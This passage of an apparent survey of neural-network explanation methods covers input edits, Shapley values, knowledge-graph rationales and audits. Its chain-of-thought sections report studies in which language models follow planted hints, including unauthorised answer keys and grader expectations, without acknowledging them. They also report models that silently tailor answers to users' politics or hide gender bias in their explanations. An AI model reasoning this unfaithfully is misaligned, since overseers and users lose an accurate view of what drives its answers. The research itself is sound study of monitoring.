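An edit can introduce something new along with the intended change. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), the image network ResNet-50 drifted towards unrelated answers such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle" when researchers blacked out 75 small squares in each photograph. A network that processes a picture as a list of patches gave more sensible answers when the researchers removed those patches from the list instead of blacking them out, but a black-box user usually cannot do this.

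Greying out or blurring an object may also remove too little of it. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), classifiers recognised photographs three times as well when the object was blurred or greyed out as when an inpainting model had removed it.

Inpainting has its own problems, which Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) documented in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. They replaced the seals in 44 drone photographs with ice or water, and a seal-detection network then found no seal in 36 of them. The paper gives an average confidence of 0.108 for the other eight, but a detection had to reach 0.40 to count. The figure fits an average over all 44 photographs with the 36 counted as zero, which would put the average for the eight at about 0.6. If so, the network's confidence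 in those eight was still fairly high, perhaps because the edits had left traces of the seals.

When the researchers asked for boats in place of seals, they got a convincing boat in only 20 photographs, and the network classified half of these boats as seals. Two similar-looking boats could be classified differently. Removing one seal sometimes raised the network's confidence in a neighbouring one. When the researchers pasted each seal onto 15 new backgrounds, the network missed the seals in only 6.4% of the pictures. These three edits suggest that the network depends more on the animals' shape and texture than on the surroundings, but that boats share some of the features it uses to recognise seals.

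Russo and colleagues checked for artefacts by comparing all the edited pictures with all the originals on a standard measure of image statistics, and found little difference. But this measure compares whole collections, so it can miss faults in individual pictures. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues compared four inpainting models and found that LaMa, the one OCCAM uses, often left unrealistic or incomplete fillings.

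Earlier steps can also cause errors. If Gemma misses a concept, OCCAM never tests it, and if SAM 3 marks too large a region, LaMa erases part of something else. OCCAM also cannot remove some reasons, such as the darkness of a background or the absence of shapes in an empty train. Removing a concept can also create a new reason for the same answer. If a type A train carries only a circle, erasing the circle leaves an empty train, which is also type A. The score hardly changes, so the circle wrongly appears irrelevant.

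### Concepts that can replace each other

Take the car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and suppose its network computes

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

where *p* and *r* are its internal probabilities for a pedestrian and a red light. A picture shows both, with *p* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.95, and removing either object lowers its probability to 0.02.

| Removed | P(stop) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
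| Nothing | 0.995 | |
| Pedestrian | 0.951 | 0.044 |
| Red light | 0.902 | 0.093 |
| Both | 0.040 | 0.955 |

An auditor who removes one object at a time would conclude that neither matters much, and might report that the car ignores pedestrians. Only removing both shows that the answer depends on the two together. OCCAM removes up to three concepts but does not solve this problem, because it selects them by their individual effects and so may never select concepts that mask each other.

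Testing every combination of concepts soon becomes impractical. Ten concepts have 1,023 combinations and twenty have about a million. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a speed of 50,000 pictures in five days for the inpainting model they used, or about nine seconds per picture on one processor. At that rate, all combinations for a single photograph would take two and a half hours with ten concepts and more than three months with twenty. A faster model helps only a little, since each further concept doubles the work.

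Shapley values divide the joint effect fairly by averaging over the orders of removal. Removing the pedestrian lowers the score by 0.044 if it is removed first and by 0.902 − 0.040 = 0.862 if it is removed second, so its value is 0.453. The red light gets 0.502, for a total of 0.955. Both concepts therefore look important. But the pedestrian's 0.453 is not the effect of any actual change to the picture, and a user who expected the score to fall by that much without the pedestrian would be wrong.

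### When a local explanation is informative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The problem is easiest to see in a loan network whose only input is income. The Shapley value of income is then the applicant's score minus the average score of all applicants. Suppose this is −0.2 for someone who earns $30,000. Two networks could both give this value, yet a slightly higher income might raise the score in one and lower it in the other. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the Shapley value whether earning slightly more would help.

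Their theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference from the average output and which treats features separately when the network does. Suppose a user tries to decide from such values whether the output rises or falls with a feature. For a sufficiently flexible class of networks,

share of rises recognised + share of falls recognised ≤ 1

in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem assumes features with many possible values, such as income, so it does not directly cover concepts that are simply present or absent. It also leaves open whether trained networks are usually as awkward as the worst case. In experiments on eight datasets, however, Shapley values and a related method were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the network repeatedly with changed inputs.

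A counterfactual reports the result of such a query, but it may reveal nothing about the network's behaviour on any other input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. Whether an explanation does this depends on what the user already knows about the network.

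Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000, and the explanation is that it would approve $34,000. If the network's score can vary in any way, it might still refuse $34,100. But if the user also knows that positive scores mean approval, that the score at $34,000 is 0.2, and that the score changes by at most 0.1 per $1,000, then the network must approve every income between $32,000 and $36,000. Alternatively, the explanation is informative if $34,000 is guaranteed to be the nearest income with a different answer, because the network must then refuse every income between $26,000 and $34,000. In practice, programs that search for counterfactuals seldom give this guarantee.

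Günther and colleagues proved similar results for several kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule for which most inputs that satisfy it get the same answer as the input being explained.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
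| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Continuous functions, trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Continuous functions, trees of any depth |

The gradient of a straight line determines the whole line, but tiny ripples on the line can give the gradient any value at a given point. Collecting more explanations does not help, since a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy any finite number of them and still take any values at other inputs.

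These results cover tables of data, and the researchers leave pictures and text to later work. They also cover only what a user can conclude with certainty. If an auditor removes the circle from 100 randomly chosen trains and the answer changes for 95, the auditor has a good estimate of how often that edit changes the answer for trains of that kind, even though the network could behave differently on the next one.

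## Writing a rationale after the answer from a knowledge graph or a language model

Some methods compose a rationale, a set of reasons for the answer, after the network has produced it. A program can retrieve supporting facts from a knowledge graph, or a language model can write the reasons. The rationale may justify the answer, explain the network, or do both. Showing that it explains the network requires separate evidence, as with the justifications from the train ontology.

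### Retrieving reasons from a knowledge graph

*Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a program for explaining predictions that an existing drug could treat another disease. It computes how specific each entity in a biomedical graph is, then searches for relevant chains of relations from the drug to the disease. It combines the best chains with ontology classes to form an explanation. The search starts from the prediction alone, whereas the ontology justifications of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite at least start from concepts detected in the network's activations.

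Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, added a language model that searches the knowledge graph and writes the answer. In their factory setting, a robot arm places screws into holes at various angles, and several models predict from the screw's geometry and the arm's attributes whether a placement will succeed. The graph describes the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, and stores the models' results and the output of explanation methods such as Shapley values. A user might ask, for example, which tasks a certain dataset influences.

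1. The program sends the question and the graph's list of classes to the language model GPT-4o, which picks the relevant class, "Dataset".
2. GPT-4o picks the entry to start from, here a dataset from September 2024.
3. The program returns what the graph contains about this entry, and GPT-4o either requests more or writes a stop word. The search also ends when a request brings nothing new.

GPT-4o then writes that the dataset influences only screw placement, because all the models for that task learned from it.

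None of these steps runs or inspects a model that predicts placements. If an answer mentions a Shapley value, the evidence about the model comes from the earlier computation of that value, not from the retrieval.

Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the system's answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and understandability, structure and length. Each rated eight answers in the role of a developer and eight in the role of a factory worker. Most ratings were in the middle or upper range, with more variation in the worker role. Since AI professionals played both roles, the study is weak evidence of how real factory workers would rate the answers. The researchers had checked the facts beforehand, so the ratings concern only the presentation.

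Another 24 questions tested the system for weaknesses. It usually corrected false premises and refused questions that were clearly about other subjects, but it tended to guess the meaning of ambiguous questions, gave guidance for actions it could not perform, and sometimes partly obeyed instructions designed to manipulate it. Bayer and colleagues did not test whether any explanation matched the behaviour of a placement model.

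### A correct path, a useful path and evidence about the model

*(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, discusses a system that recommends the drug sunitinib to a cancer patient. One path through a knowledge graph would link the patient to cancer, cancer to the anti-cancer drugs that treat it, and those drugs to sunitinib. As an explanation, this is correct but useless, since the same path would support any other anti-cancer drug.

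In a second path, the patient has clear cell renal carcinoma, a kidney cancer for which the guidelines recommend sunitinib. A doctor can check the diagnosis in the patient's record and the recommendation in the guidelines. A drug developer would probably instead need a path that describes the molecular mechanism.

Hitzler and colleagues call the first path "faithful", by which they mean only that it agrees with the system's output. Neither path shows what the recommendation depends on. The network might recommend sunitinib because the hospital that supplied its training data prescribed it to nearly everyone. To test this, an auditor could replace the diagnosis in the record with a different cancer. If the network still recommended sunitinib, the second path would be a false account of how the network reached its recommendation, though it would still be a good reason to give the original patient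 the drug.

### Outdated and missing knowledge

Suppose the guidelines now recommend a newer drug for this cancer, but nobody has updated the graph. A rationale for sunitinib would look as well founded as before. If a network trained on recent records recommended the newer drug, the program might find no path to it, and the better answer would look unsupported. Storing a date and a source with each fact would let the doctor notice the problem, but someone would still have to update the graph. Hitzler and colleagues expect keeping graphs current to get harder as they grow, especially in fast-moving fields such as healthcare and finance.

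They also want explanations to allow for patterns that contradict established knowledge, since these may be discoveries. This is especially difficult in drug repurposing, where the most valuable predictions are those that existing knowledge supports least.

Missing information in the graph can also lead to a false reason. When asked which task was easier, the system of Bayer and colleagues chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because the graph linked no models to picking. It treated this as a sign that picking needs no advanced modelling, but perhaps nobody had built or recorded such a model. A description logic reasoner would treat the missing link as unknown, whereas a language model given the same facts can draw conclusions from it.

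### Reasons stated by the model itself

If the network that gave the answer is a language model, it can also write its own rationale. Many current models write a long reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the visible answer, and the visible answer may include a further explanation. The chain of thought may influence the answer because it comes first, but an explanation that comes after the answer cannot. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed steps one at a time from a model's reasoning about medical questions and counted a step as causal only if the answer changed.

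Both kinds of text are further outputs of the network, not measurements of its activations. They show only what the model writes when it gives reasons, so researchers have to compare those reasons with what changes the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) did this for individual concepts. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

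To measure this more generally, a second language model edits the question so that one concept changes or disappears. The concept's effect is the resulting shift in the distribution of answers, which is 0 if nothing changes. The researchers also record how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, and define

faithfulness = correlation between the concepts' effects and how often explanations cite them

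One medical question concerned a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed during cheerleading practice and refused food and further treatment. The table shows three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

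A doctor reading these explanations would be wrong about which finding mattered most to the model. Across 30 medical questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three models, all of which are now old.

### Planted hints

Most newer tests add a cue instead of editing one. The researchers put a question to the model twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

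acknowledgement rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches

Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with five kinds of written hint, which changed 10,276 answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

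The table gives the rates for each kind of hint. One language model judged every case in the third column. The last column comes from a search for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the cases where the search found none.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
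| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of it, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model's reasoning can mention the opinion, present the answer as worked out independently, and still arrive at the professor's choice. Whether this counts as acknowledgement depends partly on the definition, so a single rate for "faithful reasoning" means little without the judge's instructions.

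Users who see only the answer learn much less than those who can also read the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some of the gap may arise because visible answers are shorter.

#### Hints that need a calculation

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (October 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used only questions that a model could usually answer correctly without help. They measured how often the model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer without a hint. For a simple hint in the metadata, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

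Other hints required a calculation, such as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. Here 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, or option C. For most models, the rate of following a hint without acknowledging it fell close to zero with these hints. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

A model may need to write out a calculation to do it, but it can act on a professor's opinion or an applicant's gender without writing anything. Stated reasons are therefore likely to be least complete about simple cues, which include many of the biases an auditor would look for. However, need doesn't fully explain what the models wrote, since they often wrote out calculations when they didn't have to.

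#### Preferences found in e-mails and notes

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ordinary influence, the user's political views. A user might, for example, ask about a local vote on resettling refugees. The cue to the user's views appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an e-mail search. It is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model must infer the views. The researchers counted only answers that took a side on questions where the model had taken no side without the cue.

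Suppose 50 of 100 such answers follow the user's preference, and the reasoning behind 30 of these states the decision to adapt the answer. The rate of stated decisions is 60%, and the rate of unstated adaptation is

0.50 · (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Unstated adaptation was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated adaptation became more common with user messages.

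### Whether an omission makes the reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. No short text can list everything that influenced a large network. In three small models, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in up to 60% of the cases that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it, even though it left out the hint.

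They also generated many reasoning texts per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Generating more texts hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or visual marks. A user normally reads only one text, and its chance of mentioning the hint could be much lower than 90%. If each text independently had a 13% chance, the chance for 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%.

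The objection is correct that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one for a user who wants to know whether gender affected a hiring recommendation.

### Predicting the model from its reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Eighteen language models answered questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it.

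gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82.5%, the gain is 0.075/0.25 = 30% of the possible improvement. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%, so the explanations of all 18 models helped.

Explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer helped almost as much, however.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
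|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is consistent but small. About nine tenths of the gain is available from another model given only the question and the answer, presumably because different models weigh factors such as symptoms or incomes in similar ways. A good rationale can therefore make a network's answers fairly predictable without containing any information from inside the network.

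The predictions fail when a model departs from the usual criteria. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve and hit the men again.

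### Using a rationale to judge the answer

Often a user mainly wants to know whether an answer is right. The doctor can look up the guideline for sunitinib whether or not the network used it, and can reject the recommendation if the diagnosis is wrong or the guideline is misquoted. Hitzler and colleagues suggest that such independently verifiable evidence could make rationales written after the answer trustworthy. A rationale that can be checked this way has an advantage over a list of active neurons, which a doctor cannot compare with anything in medicine.

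The check is fairer if the program also retrieves reasons against the answer and for the alternatives. A program that searches only for support may find a path for even a poor recommendation, as the first sunitinib path shows.

Readers also need knowledge to use a rationale in this way. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of commercial language models on medical questions, physicians distinguished between the models' responses, while lay participants rated all the models' explanations as about equally good. Misleading hints also lowered the models' accuracy considerably, even when the models acknowledged them. Such an acknowledgement can therefore warn a reader who knows that the hint is unreliable, but it does not improve the answer.

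## What each family can tell a user about the same network

Researchers usually test each method on networks and data they choose themselves, which makes the three families hard to compare. An invented case avoids this problem because the real reason for the network's answers is known.

### A network that relies on a watermark

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 pictures of trains as "type A" or "not type A". No train is empty, so the type A trains are the 500 war trains, each with a passenger car and a reinforced car. A picture agency's watermark appears on the pictures of 450 war trains and 50 other trains. The training pictures had the same pattern, and the network learned to classify them by the watermark alone.

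| | Watermark | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
| War trains | 450 | 50 |
| Other trains | 50 | 450 |
| Network's answer | Type A | Not type A |

A surrogate tree with the single test "is it a war train?" agrees with the network on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, 450 from each group. Its fidelity is therefore 90%, although its test is not the one the network uses. An analyst would see no problem with this figure, because Craven and Shavlik's trees had fidelities of 86–96%, and more pictures from the same agency would give 90% again. If the analyst places watermarks at random on half of each group, agreement falls to 50%, because the tree and the network then agree only on the 250 marked war trains and the 250 unmarked other trains.

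If the tree can also test for a watermark, that one split reproduces all 1,000 answers. A standard program would choose it because its information gain is 1, compared with 0.53 for "war train". Trepan Reloaded might still put "war train" first. With the multipliers from the loan example (0.54 for a general concept and 0.27 for a specific one), the modified gains would be 0.29 for "war train" and 0.27 for "watermark".

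The network has no concept layer, so engineers who want one have to change the network. They could train a new network on the same pictures, with annotations for the two kinds of car. The new network's explanations would mention wagons, probably correctly, but they would describe that network, not the one in service.

It takes less work to attach a concept layer to the old network's activations. If these activations encode only the watermark, a unit for "war train" can respond only to the watermark, which makes it right for 90% of the pictures. The user can see that the unit is wrong for the 50 other trains with a watermark and can correct the answer by setting it to 0, but still does not learn what caused the error. Adding a "watermark" unit may not help, because both units would carry the same information and training could give the weight to either.

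A probe for "war train" would also reach 90% on these activations. Its direction would get a high TCAV score because it is actually the direction of the watermark. If the analyst passed the probe's outputs to a reasoner with the train ontology, the reasoner would find a justification for all 500 type A answers, 50 of them based on a false observation. With a probe that did detect war trains, the reasoner would find no justification for those 50 answers, which would at least be a warning. In practice, the activations would probably retain some information about wagons too, so a probe could detect passenger cars even though the network does not use them.

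Suppose also that one neuron is active exactly when there is a watermark. Concept induction would give the label "war train" a coverage of 0.90. War trains without watermarks would never activate the neuron, but 90% of the war trains in new pictures from the same agency would, which is enough to confirm the wrong label under the 80% rule of Dalal and colleagues.

Finally, an analyst can edit the pictures. Turning circles into squares removes the passenger cars from the 450 marked war trains, and the network still classifies all 450 as type A. Erasing the watermarks changes the network's answer for all 500 pictures it had classified as type A.

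| Method | Result without "watermark" in the vocabulary | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | "War train", fidelity 90% | "Watermark", fidelity 100% |
| Concept layer on the old activations | "War train" unit, right for 90% of pictures | Weight on "watermark", "war train" or both |
| Probe | Detects "war train" with 90% accuracy | Detects "watermark" with 100% accuracy |
| Neuron label | "War train", coverage 0.90 | "Watermark", coverage 1.00 |
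| Input edit | Removing passenger cars changes no answers | Removing watermarks changes every type A answer |

Without the word "watermark", only the input edit reveals a problem by itself. It shows that passenger cars don't affect the answer, but not what does. If none of the pictures from another source had the watermark, the network would never answer "type A", which would reveal the problem with the other explanations as well.

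The analyst can also look through the 100 pictures on which the tree and the network disagree. Fifty of them show other trains that the network classified as type A, all with the same watermark, which a person would probably notice. A sparse autoencoder might isolate the watermark as a feature without a list of concepts. But about nine in ten of the pictures that activate this feature would show war trains, so the feature could easily be misnamed.

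Once "watermark" is in the vocabulary, the tree, the probe and the neuron label all favour it over "war train", but these results are still correlations. If every watermark had a thin white border, the network might be responding to the border. To find out, the analyst would have to remove one without the other.

### Five questions about a network

The table compares the families by the question a user wants to answer, and gives the access that each family needs.

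| Question | Family and access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Ante hoc: training | Which concept scores the last step used, and how | Why the network gave those scores |
| | White-box: file | Which neurons or directions the output depends on | That their names fit, unless tests on new inputs confirm them |
| | Black-box: queries | Which edits to this input change the output | How the network computes the output |
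| What would change it? | Ante hoc: training | Which corrected concept scores would change it | Whether a change in the world would change those scores |
| | White-box: file | Which changes to the activations would change it | Whether any real input produces such activations |
| | Black-box: queries | Whether a particular edited input gets another answer | That no smaller edit would do, unless the search guarantees it |
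| What does the network represent? | Ante hoc: training | How well each unit matches the annotations | That a unit carries nothing else, because of leakage |
| | White-box: file | Which chosen concepts a probe can detect | A complete list, or that the network uses what the probe detects |
| | Black-box: queries | Which differences between inputs affect the answers | Anything that does not affect them |
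| Does a rule always hold? | Ante hoc: training | That the outputs obey an enforced rule, given the detected concepts | That the concepts have their proper meaning, because of reasoning shortcuts |
| | White-box: file | A proof for every input, if the network is small enough | The same for most large networks |
| | Black-box: queries | That it fails, from one counterexample | That it never fails |
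| Does the network ignore a cue? | Ante hoc: training | That the last step has no unit for the cue | That no other unit carries it |
| | White-box: file | That removing a known direction for the cue changes nothing | That no other direction carries it |
| | Black-box: queries | How often changing the cue changes the answer in a sample | That it never matters on other inputs |

#### Rules that always hold

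*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One such assumption is a limit on how fast the output can change, as in the loan example of Günther and colleagues. An auditor who can only query the system usually cannot verify that this limit holds.

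With a logical description of the whole model, a program can look for a formal explanation, a set of conditions that guarantees the model's answer for every possible input that meets them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses background knowledge to exclude inputs that cannot occur. Suppose a model approves a train for passengers if it has a passenger car and is not empty. If all combinations of features are allowed, both conditions are needed to guarantee approval. If the background knowledge includes the rule that a train with a passenger car is never empty, the first condition is enough.

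The same knowledge improves answers to "why not" questions by ruling out impossible changes. Without it, a program might report that the model would reject an approved train if the train were empty and nothing else changed, even though the train has a passenger car and so can't be empty.

Yu and colleagues also extract background knowledge from a dataset automatically. A rule that holds for every train in the dataset may fail for a new one, and then the guarantee fails too. Their program reports which knowledge each explanation relied on so that a person can check it.

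#### Cues that the network should ignore

Queries can usefully test a cue that someone has already thought of. Suppose an auditor adds a watermark to 300 randomly chosen pictures and none of the network's answers change. If the watermark changed more than 1% of answers for pictures of this kind, the chance of seeing no change in 300 pictures would be less than 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the watermark changes no more than 1% of answers, though only for similar pictures.

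Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about what activations can show. They give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user's opinions. If no classifier could determine from the activations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, they argue, this would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any set of sample answers.

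The argument is valid, but its condition will rarely hold. A model that understands the conversation will probably represent what the user wrote about their politics, whether or not it adapts its answers. If a probe detects the user's politics, the auditor still has to test whether the model uses the information. A probe that doesn't detect them may be too weak. The method is more promising for information that a network does not need to represent.

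### Comparisons on the same task

Few experiments compare methods from different families on one network. One comparison applied OCCAM, a black-box method, and CE-FAM, a white-box method, to the same three image classifiers, but it mostly measured how well the methods located objects. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to what a user would ask, and found that several methods that read activations did no better than a reader with only the transcript.

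Other studies compare methods within one family or compare sources of concepts. Dalal and colleagues tested three ways of naming the same neurons, all of which need activations. Mollapour and colleagues compared two sources of concept scores and got mixed results, which support their view that users should treat a concept score as a claim to be tested.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of the user comparisons. Its 501 participants, divided into groups, used an AI classifier to help them decide whether to pick mushrooms. Some saw heat maps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, some saw the most similar example pictures, and others saw concepts found by Network Dissection.

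Similar examples improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied between mushrooms. Explanations helped most when they gave a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a correct one. Named concepts are therefore not automatically more helpful than pictures. The result may also depend on the task, because people can compare two mushrooms by eye without knowing the names of their parts, but comparing brain scans or loan applications this way would be harder.

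In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with an AI system that explained its advice with heat maps, text or both. The researchers varied whether the advice and the explanations were correct. Practitioners relied on the system too much when it gave only text explanations, and adding heat maps reduced this effect. Text can describe a medical finding convincingly even when the finding is absent, and a heat map at least shows the practitioner where to look for it.

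A study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) resembles the watermark case. Participants looked for irrelevant concepts in two kinds of model so that the researchers could remove those concepts. PIP-Net learns visual patterns, and participants saw the ten image patches that best matched each pattern. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a layer of text concepts to a trained network.

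The researchers had put some potentially misleading concepts into the second model's vocabulary. The task therefore tests whether people recognise an irrelevant concept when they see its name, not whether they would discover one that nobody had listed. Patches can reveal an unlisted cue if the viewer recognises it. The instructions also warned participants about misleading cues, using the example of a model that identifies wolves by the snow behind them, but ordinary users get no such warning.

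### Studies with users

Most other user studies test a single family, and many test only whether people understand or like an explanation. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) used concept induction to explain differences between sets of data, with a class hierarchy derived from Wikipedia that was later used to name neurons. They concluded that the resulting explanations can be meaningful to people. The finding concerns how people understand descriptions of data, so it does not show that the concepts describe what a neural network's computation depends on.

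In a follow-up, *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), people compared concepts only on how easy they were to understand. They rated those written by humans highest, followed by those from GPT-4 and then those from the concept induction program ECII. Unlike GPT-4's concepts, however, ECII's follow from the annotations and the class hierarchy by a procedure that anyone can check.

*FaCT* (2025) tested whether people can interpret the concepts an image network uses. The researchers took 200 concepts from their own model and 60 from a simpler one, and showed participants the ten pictures that activated each concept most, with the relevant parts highlighted. They also showed the 200 concepts from their own model without highlighting, which made 460 questions in all. They divided the questions among ten groups and received 38 complete responses, or about four answers per question.

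Highlighting could matter a great deal for identifying the watermark. The chance that ten randomly chosen pictures with a watermark all show war trains is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A participant who saw such a set without highlighting would probably name the concept "war train" and consider it perfectly interpretable.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a different kind of rating. Volunteers judged whether explanations named visible features, whether they "faithfully describe the image", and whether they had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. Volunteers can check the first two against the image, but they can only guess at the third because they see no intervention that would test it.

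The evaluation also included only pictures that the models had classified correctly. In the watermark case, this would remove exactly the 100 pictures that show the flaw. The explanation "war train" would then deserve the highest rating for every remaining type A picture.

*Clarity* (2026) set a more demanding task. Participants saw only a model's active concepts, supporting ones in green and opposing ones in red, and had to judge whether its prediction was correct. *Clarity* used this study to validate a measure that scores a few relevant concepts above long or inconsistent lists. The task favours explanations that reveal errors, unless the concept scores are wrong in the same way as the prediction. With the layer on the watermark network's activations, "war train" would be green for all 500 type A answers, including the 50 wrong ones.

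Two studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined actual decisions. In the second study, results improved when the researchers excluded participants who had not interacted with the system. The researchers acknowledge that more motivated people may have been more likely to interact, but consider this an incomplete explanation because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement in the first study. Showing that interaction causes better decisions would still require an experiment that assigns it at random.

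Such evidence is scarce. In *Sobre a Interação entre Inteligência Artificial Explicável (XAI) e Ontologias*, Maddalena, Baião and colleagues reviewed 31 articles on ontologies and explainable AI, most of them from a search covering 2018 to 2025. They credited 17 with contributing to research on how ontologies affect the expressiveness of explanations or users' understanding, but found that empirical validation remains limited. The Trepan Reloaded study is one of the few that measured people's performance with and without an ontology, and it tested how well they understood the trees, not the network.

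None of these experiments gave users an ante hoc, a white-box and a black-box explanation of the same decisions and then measured whether the users could tell what the decisions depended on. The watermark case suggests that researchers could do this by training a network on a planted cue, giving each group of participants a different kind of explanation, and asking them to predict the network's answers to pictures in which the cue and the intended concept point to different answers.

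### How much access an auditor needs

An outside auditor can use only the methods that the system's owner permits. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, white-box access, several levels of grey-box access between them, and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. They argue that rigorous audits need more than queries.

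One argument against relying on queries alone is that a system has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who does not think of watermarks, for example, will not test for them. Queries also do not let an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault.

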